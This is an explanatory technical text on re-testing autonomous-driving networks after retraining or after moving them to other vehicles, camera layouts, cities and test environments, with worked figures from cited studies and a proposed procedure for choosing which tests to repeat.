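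The average failure rate can fall even when retraining introduces new faults. If the old version failed 50 of 1,000 tests and the new one fails 30, retraining may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 45 and caused 25. In *CriticalScenes* (2026), retraining UniAD on generated scenes lowered its overall collision rate slightly, from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent. Collisions with stationary objects became rarer, but frontal and side collisions became a little more common. Testers therefore need to compare the versions test by test, including on tests that the old version passed. Tests that it only narrowly passed are especially worth repeating, because if the car stopped 30 centimetres short of a child, a small change in braking could cause a collision.

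Past failures remain useful, but replaying one exactly can mislead. If a child steps out from behind a parked van and the retrained car arrives half a second later than the old one did, she may already have crossed, and the car passes without having to react. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) therefore turns one failure into a family of variants with the same root cause. After an update, engineers run the whole family to see whether the fault persists, weakens or disappears. In this example, they might vary when the child steps out, so that she still crosses the car's path in some variants.

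Once failures have been added to a network's training data, a fair test needs similar failures from other recordings. Wang and colleagues retrained P3 on altered scenes and tested it on scenes from 409 recordings they had kept out of training. Its collision rate fell from 32.0 to 17.7 per cent in scenes designed to make P3 fail. It also fell from 14.0 to 11.6 per cent in scenes designed to make NMP fail, and from 8.5 to 7.3 per cent in unmodified traffic.

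But the program had generated those scenes before the retraining, so a new search may find a higher rate than 17.7 per cent. The original P3 looked far safer in scenes built against other systems than in scenes built against itself. A retrained network probably resembles its predecessor more than P3 resembles NMP, so the gap should be smaller. The team has to run the search again on the new version to measure that gap.

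## Whether findings transfer between vehicles, sensor layouts and test environments

A developer can also install an unchanged network in another vehicle. A truck carries its cameras higher than a car and needs more room to stop. It may also drive in a different city, and its developers may test it in a different simulator. Each of these changes can invalidate some earlier findings but not others, so it helps to consider them separately.

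### A camera tilted by one degree

One clue to a pedestrian's distance is where her feet appear in the image. On a flat road, a level camera shows them $fH/Z$ pixels below the horizon, by the same formula as for an object's height in the image, except that $H$ is now the height of the camera. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera height of 1.5 metres, the feet of a pedestrian 50 metres away are 30 pixels below the horizon. A network that relies on this clue, and expects the camera it was trained with, will misjudge the distance when the camera changes:

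| Change to the camera | Feet below the expected horizon | Apparent distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 pixels | 50 m |
| Tilted up by 1 degree | 47 pixels | 32 m |
| Tilted down by 1 degree | 13 pixels | 120 m |
| Raised from 1.5 to 2.3 m | 46 pixels | 33 m |
| Field of view narrowed from 80 to 60 degrees, same number of pixels | 44 pixels | 34 m |

Moving a camera also changes what it can see. A camera in the bumper is 1.5 metres ahead of one behind the windscreen, so it reaches the corner of a parked van first. At 17 mph, it can see a child behind the van 0.2 seconds earlier.

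Many networks receive each camera's position and angle along with its images. In principle, they could use this information to correct for a change in camera placement, but they often fail to.

### Correct camera positions that make the result worse

In *Towards Viewpoint Robustness in Bird’s Eye View Segmentation*, Klinghoffer, Philion and colleagues (2023) used images from 43 real drives to train a network that marks the objects in a front-camera image on a top-down map. No public recordings offered large differences in camera position, so the team tested the network in Nvidia's simulator. They scored it by the overlap between the marked and true areas, where 1 is a perfect match.

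| Camera in the test | Original network | Original network, told that the camera had not moved | Network retrained on redrawn images |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.170 | 0.170 | – |
| Pitch −10 degrees | 0.014 | 0.078 | 0.165 |
| Pitch −5 degrees | 0.037 | 0.141 | 0.161 |
| Pitch +5 degrees | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.173 |
| Moved 1.5 m along the car | 0.017 | 0.156 | 0.174 |
| Raised by 0.2 m | 0.094 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
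| Raised by 0.8 m | 0.003 | 0.170 | 0.214 |

Raising the camera by 20 centimetres, a difference that could easily exist between two car models, reduced the network's score by almost half. The middle column shows why. When the camera was 80 centimetres higher, the network scored almost nothing with the correct camera position and 0.170 with the old one. It could handle the new images but not position values unlike those in its training data. With a 10-degree tilt, using the old values recovered less than half of the lost score, so the change in the images also contributed to the loss.

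In a separate experiment, Klinghoffer and colleagues trained the same type of network in the CARLA simulator, and it failed for a different reason. Real cameras always have small calibration errors, but the simulated camera's position never varied, so the network learned to ignore the position values. The later drop in performance therefore came from the images alone. Two teams could see the same design fail after the same change but need different fixes.

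Another design in that experiment, Lift-Splat-Shoot, was much less sensitive to height because it adds up the features in each vertical column. When the camera turned sideways, the model's map turned by the same angle. A simple rotation can correct that error, but there is no equally simple correction for a tilt.

For the last column of the table, the team estimated the depth of every pixel in the training images and redrew the images from the new camera position. This recovered nearly all of the loss without any new recordings. The figures are slightly too favourable, because each comes from whichever of three networks, trained with different shares of redrawn images, scored best on the test. The networks trained only on redrawn images did worse than those trained on a mixture, probably because redrawing introduces faults of its own.

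### The same camera change in different planners

A less accurate map does not always lead to a worse plan. Hashimoto, Goto and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Viewpoint-Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving with 3D Foundation Model Priors*, compare end-to-end planners on real recordings redrawn from other camera positions. The table gives the percentage of collisions along the planned paths:

| Planner | Original camera | Pitch −10 degrees | Raised by 1 m | Moved 1 m along the car |
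|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| SparseDrive | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| World4Drive | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.29 | 6.40 |
| VR-Drive | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Tilting the camera harmed VAD's performance most, while shifting it along the car had almost no effect. The same shift made World4Drive's rate 25 times as high, so a tester who chose camera changes based on VAD's results would have skipped the worst one for World4Drive. VR-Drive, which had been trained on images redrawn from many positions, performed best after every change.

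Hashimoto and colleagues also traced the cause of the failure in their extended version of World4Drive. With the camera shifted along the car, the model's planned paths were off by 6.61 metres on average. When the team calculated the 3D positions of pixels from the old camera position instead of the true one, the error fell to 0.51 metres, about the same as before the shift. This agrees with the middle column of Klinghoffer and colleagues' experiment, although the networks and tasks differed.

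The collision rates give little evidence of how planners handle hard situations. AD-MLP, a planner that receives no images and uses only the car's own motion, had a smaller path error than every camera-based planner in the comparison, even when those planners used the original cameras. Most of the recordings must therefore show driving in which continuing much as before is good enough, so a planner could do well on them and still hit a child who steps out from behind a van.

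### Virtual cameras

Another remedy is to change the network's input instead of the network. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a program that warps camera images before they reach a steering network, so that they appear to come from a standard position 1.47 metres above the rear axle and 1.77 metres in front of it. The same network can then work in cars whose cameras are mounted elsewhere. The warped images cannot show parts of the road that the real camera does not see, but these gaps are small beyond a few metres ahead.

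In *UniDrive*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to vehicles with several cameras. They trained a detector in CARLA on images from six cameras with an 80-degree field of view and tested it on the same routes with other camera layouts. The scores are average precision out of 100, averaged over six classes of road user.

| Cameras in the test | Ordinary detector | With virtual cameras |
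|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Six of 80 degrees, placed differently | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Five of 75 degrees | 30.4 | 65.2 |
| Six of 70 degrees | 16.4 | 68.9 |
| Six of 60 degrees | 1.8 | 59.6 |
| Eight of 50 degrees | 0.4 | 61.2 |

For pedestrians alone, the change from 80-degree to 60-degree cameras lowered the ordinary detector's score from 55.8 to 0.6. With virtual cameras, the score fell only from 58.6 to 57.0. Changing the field of view reduced detection performance far more than moving the cameras did. If several vehicle models share a detector, using the same lenses on all of them may therefore matter more than using the same mounting points. But the results come from one detector in one simulator.

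The virtual images also contain errors. Redrawing an image from another position requires the distance to whatever each pixel shows. UniDrive assumes that nearby pixels show the ground and that everything else lies on a cylinder at a fixed distance. Suppose a camera is 1.6 metres high and a child stands 10 metres ahead, with her chest 1 metre above the road. The line from the camera through her chest meets the ground at 26.7 metres, so the program may place her chest at that distance. If the virtual camera is half a metre to one side and the focal length is 1,000 pixels, her chest should shift by 50 pixels but shifts by only 19. Her feet, which are on the ground, shift by the correct amount, so she appears to lean. Virtual cameras can therefore introduce corner cases that neither the original network nor the original images would produce.

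Findings can also fail to transfer between stereo cameras with different spacings. A stereo network measures distance from how far an object shifts between two images, and the shift grows with the spacing of the cameras. *StereoCarla* (2025) reports that a network trained with cameras 10 centimetres apart was off by 0.25 pixels on average at that spacing, but by 12.4 pixels at 54 centimetres. A network trained at 54 centimetres was off by only 0.27 pixels at 10 centimetres, so a finding can transfer in only one direction. Training at five spacings from 10 to 300 centimetres gave errors close to or below the best single-spacing result at each spacing.

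### Measuring how far apart two layouts are

A team with a dozen vehicle models cannot test every network on every layout in full. Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, propose a distance between camera layouts to show where transfer will be hardest. A program pairs each camera $i$ of layout $A$ with a camera $j$ of layout $B$ so that the total difference is as small as possible. The difference within a pair is

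$$C_{ij} = \lambda_t\, \Delta t_{ij} + \lambda_r\, \Delta r_{ij} + \lambda_f\, \Delta f_{ij},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the distance between the two cameras, $\Delta r$ the angle between their orientations, $\Delta f$ the difference in their fields of view, and the $\lambda$s are weights. If $\bar C$ is the average over the pairs and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of cameras, the distance between the layouts is

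$$D(A,B) = \alpha\, \bar C + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{|N_A - N_B|}{\max(N_A, N_B)}.$$

Suppose one layout has eight cameras and the other six, and the paired cameras are 0.5 metres and 10 degrees (0.17 radians) apart. With all weights at 1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, the distance is 0.46. If the fields of view also differ by 15 degrees, the distance rises to about 8, so the result depends heavily on the relative weights of metres and degrees.

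To test the distance measure, Bader and colleagues placed 14 camera layouts on a sports car, an SUV, a fire engine and a heavy goods vehicle in the CARLA simulator. They recorded the movements of all traffic once and replayed them for each layout, so only the cameras differed. The distance correlated strongly with the loss in detection performance, and they recommend using it to rank transfers by expected difficulty.

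The distance is useful for a first decision about where to test. But it is the same in both directions and for every network, while the loss in performance varies with both. In the UniDrive experiments, a detector trained on one layout scored 9.2 on another, while a detector trained on the second scored 4.6 on the first. VAD and World4Drive also reacted in opposite ways to the same shift. A small distance therefore does not justify skipping the tests altogether.

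### The same detector in a car and in a truck

The replayed scenes don't test how each vehicle brakes, because every vehicle follows the same recorded path. In service, differences in braking can cause one vehicle to fail where another passes, even if the software responds identically in both.

A vehicle travelling at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$. From 15 metres per second (34 mph), a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs 14.1 metres, and a truck that brakes at 5 needs 22.5. If an obstacle is 18 metres ahead and both start braking at once, the car stops in time and the truck hits it. A delay changes the comparison:

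| | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance without delay | 14.1 m | 22.5 m |
| Stopping distance with a half-second delay | 21.6 m | 30.0 m |
| Impact speed at 18 m, without delay | No impact | 6.7 m/s |
| Impact speed at 18 m, with delay | 7.5 m/s | 11.0 m/s |

With the half-second delay, both vehicles hit the obstacle at 18 metres. The outcomes differ only for obstacles between 21.6 and 30 metres away, which the truck hits and the car does not. Suppose low sun prevents the detector from recognising a child until she is 25 metres away. The car avoids her despite the late detection, but the truck hits her. In the terms of ISO 21448, the low sun is a triggering condition for the truck but not for the car, although the detector makes the same error in both.

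A vehicle's length also affects whether a situation is dangerous. At 5 metres per second, a car 5 metres long clears a junction 10 metres wide in 3 seconds, while a truck 16 metres long takes 5.2. Another vehicle approaching at 13 metres per second covers 39 metres while the car clears the junction and 68 metres while the truck does. If that vehicle starts 50 metres away, the car can go first safely, but it is dangerous for the truck to do so.

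A lidar's mounting height affects what it can detect close to the vehicle. If the lowest beam points 25 degrees below the horizontal, a lidar 2 metres above the road can detect a child 1.2 metres tall standing 3 metres in front of it. If the lidar is 3.5 metres above the road, the lowest beam passes 0.9 metres over her head. Bader and colleagues cite several studies that found a strong effect of lidar placement on detection. A truck with its lidar at 3.5 metres would need another sensor near its bumper, and the network would then receive a combination of data that it was not trained on.

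Hoss and colleagues count sensor mounting positions as part of the perception system under test. By that definition, a team that moves a camera has a new system to test, even if the code is unchanged. Similarly, Waymo engineers Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor2Sensor*, call testing on each vehicle platform "non-negotiable" for safety-critical systems, even for networks trained on data from many kinds of vehicle.

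### A new city

Moving a test to another place can change the correct response as well as the images. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after stopping, but in New York City this is generally illegal. A car that makes the turn legally elsewhere would break the law there, even with the same detections and the same plan. Testers can still use the recorded drive, but they have to replace the test oracle and judge the drive again. The same applies to a finding about stopped school buses, since the duty to stop for them depends on local law.

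Road layout can expose existing faults in the software. Apollo's planner failed to change between lanes that were slightly too far apart. This failure was found on a simulated map, but it would matter in any city with such lanes. A team that knows the cause can check the map for lanes like these before the first drive.

The effect of location is hard to measure because recordings from different places usually come from different cars. A detector may respond to differences between the cameras, as the one by Schmidt and colleagues probably did. Driving the same car through two cities would better isolate the effect of location.

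A planner can also drive worse on unfamiliar streets when its perception is perfect. Gerstenecker and colleagues tested driving models on simulated routes with deliberate changes to standard situations. The score of PlanT 2.0 fell by 25.0 per cent, although the simulator gave it the true position of every object. The scores of the three strongest models that use sensors fell by 15.1 to 23.1 per cent. Because the changes were deliberate and simulated, the results don't predict how much worse a car would drive after a move from Phoenix to Denver.

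Dashcam videos from the new city can help before the cars arrive. Wang, Sun and colleagues trained a network to turn a dashcam video into the eight camera views and lidar scan that a particular vehicle would have recorded. Nobody had matching pairs of dashcam videos and vehicle recordings, so they reconstructed about 100,000 ten-second scenes in 3D from existing vehicle recordings and rendered each as a dashcam would have filmed it.

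Dashcam owners tend to save and share unusual events, so the videos contain many corner cases. However, a dashcam films only what is in front of it, and the network generates the other views, so a cyclist in a generated side view may never have existed. The team scored how realistic the images look and how closely they match real ones, but these scores do not establish that a driving system would react to the images as it would on the street.

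### Simulator, test track and road

Changing the test environment can alter a result even if the vehicle and the street stay the same. When Klinghoffer and colleagues tested one network on real and simulated images from the same camera position, the scores differed by 0.075, about as much as the score fell when the camera was raised by 20 centimetres. They considered this difference acceptable because they wanted to compare camera positions with one another, but it would be too large for a team that wants to know how often the network fails on the road.

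Hoss and colleagues explain why perception depends more on the environment than planning does. Simulation can replace much of the real-world testing of components that consist mostly of software. A planner, for example, processes an object list the same way whether the list comes from a simulator or from real sensors. But sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are difficult to reproduce. For instance, a camera facing a low sun produces reflections that depend on its lens and coatings.

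To find out how far a simulator can replace a test track, a team can run the same tests in both. Suppose it runs 200:

| | Fails on the track | Passes on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in simulation | 10 | 170 |

The simulator and track results agree on 182 of the 200 tests, or 91 per cent, but a simulator in which every test passed would agree with the track on 178, or 89 per cent. Only 12 of the 22 track failures also occurred in this simulator, and 8 of the simulator's 20 failures did not occur on the track. A report on agreement should therefore state these two shares as well as the overall agreement.

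Even perfect agreement between the two environments covers only the tests that both can run. Track tests almost never include a real child or a car that cuts in at motorway speed, so the most dangerous situations often cannot be compared.

### Allocating tests by a formal ODD

A team with several test environments has to decide which tests to run where. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Methodology for Test Case Allocation based on a Formalized ODD*, automate part of that decision. They write the ODD in a form that a program can read, following ISO 34503, and add four ratings from 1 (low) to 3 (high):

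- how well the environment protects people from harm during the test
- how complex a test it can stage
- how faithfully it reproduces the surroundings
- how faithfully it reproduces the system under test

Each test case is described by the conditions and ratings it needs, and each environment by what it can provide. A program compares the two descriptions field by field. Simulators typically rate high for protection and low for fidelity, while test tracks are the reverse. Because the ratings can also depend on the conditions, this method is more useful than a general preference for one environment.

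In one example, a truck reverses to a loading dock while a fixed camera checks that nobody is behind it. The system operates only in daylight, when a low sun can dazzle the camera. The researchers rated the CARLA simulator's fidelity to the system as medium, except when the sun is no more than 10 degrees above the horizon and at a compass bearing between 116 and 136 degrees, where they rated it low. For a glare test in that range, the program rejected CARLA and accepted a scale model of the truck with a real camera.

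The program applies a judgement people have already made. Skoglund and colleagues support the low rating with two pictures, one from each environment, and give no detection rates. A comparison like the one with 200 tests would be better evidence. Each rating also holds only for what the test is meant to measure, since the scale model may be suitable for testing glare but not braking.

The comparison of numbers is also flawed, because it checks only that the required value does not exceed the maximum the environment can provide. If a climate chamber works from 5 to 40 degrees Celsius and a test needs −10, the program would accept the chamber because −10 is less than 40. Skoglund and colleagues acknowledge that ranges with both a lower and an upper limit need a better rule. They describe the method as a proof of concept, and it leaves out cost and scheduling.

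### What rules and standards ask of reused evidence

Skoglund and colleagues note that proposals for the regulatory approval of automated vehicles combine evidence from several test environments, not only the road. Their method should help an outside assessor check whether each test took place in a suitable environment.

An early example of such a rule is the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, which Hoss and colleagues reviewed in its original form. It required the manufacturer to demonstrate a minimum field of view to a technical service, an independent testing body. The tests included small targets, such as pedestrians and motorcycles, near the edge of that field, and the technical service chose and varied the exact values. A field of view depends on where the sensors sit, so one vehicle's results could not automatically be applied to another with a different layout. A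 new planner on the same vehicle would not change the field of view, but it could affect the regulation's collision avoidance tests.

Voluntary standards leave more to the manufacturer. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, lists claims that a company must support with evidence but does not prescribe the tests. For perception, the evidence must include at least the rates of missed and falsely detected objects. If a company reuses those rates for another vehicle, it has to argue that they still apply. Using the same software is weak support for that argument, given the losses that Klinghoffer and colleagues measured.

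ISO 26262 has a procedure for developing components before the target vehicle is known. The developers state their assumptions about the vehicle, and whoever installs the component checks them. Hoss and colleagues suggest that this could be a model for perception systems. A detector might come with the assumptions "camera between 1.4 and 1.6 metres high, pitch within 1 degree, first detection needed at 25 metres". The truck would violate the assumptions about camera height and detection distance, and its developers would know which evidence they could not reuse.

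### Deciding which tests to repeat

A team that moves its software from a car to a truck can begin by listing everything that has changed, including the values the software reads as well as the visible parts. In the experiments with moved cameras, much of the drop in performance came from the position values, which a tester who had listed only "camera raised by 0.8 metres" might have overlooked.

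The team then traces which earlier findings depended on something in the list:

| Finding in the car | What it depends on | What to do for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Detector misses scooter riders at dusk | Network, camera position and lens | Repeat with the truck's cameras |
| Low sun delays detection to 25 m | Lens, camera angle, stopping distance | Repeat with a real camera, then judge against 30 m |
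| Car stops for a child 25 m ahead | Detection, delay, brakes | Repeat on a track with a dummy |
| Car safely goes first with a 50 m gap | Length and acceleration | Recalculate the critical gap, then test around it |
| Planner waits forever after choosing a new route at a stop line | Planner code | Keep, but include in the sample |

Passes deserve the same treatment as failures. The third and fourth findings are passes, and the truck could fail both tests.

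The last step is to check the tracing. Suppose 400 tests appear to depend on nothing that has changed. The team reruns 59 of them, chosen at random. If more than 5 per cent of the 400 would now give a different result, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If all 59 results are unchanged, the team can keep the other 341 results and state the remaining risk. If any result differs, the team has to find out why. For example, the planner may read the vehicle's length from a settings file that was missing from the list. The team then adds the file, traces all 400 tests again, repeats those that depend on it, and draws a new sample from the rest.
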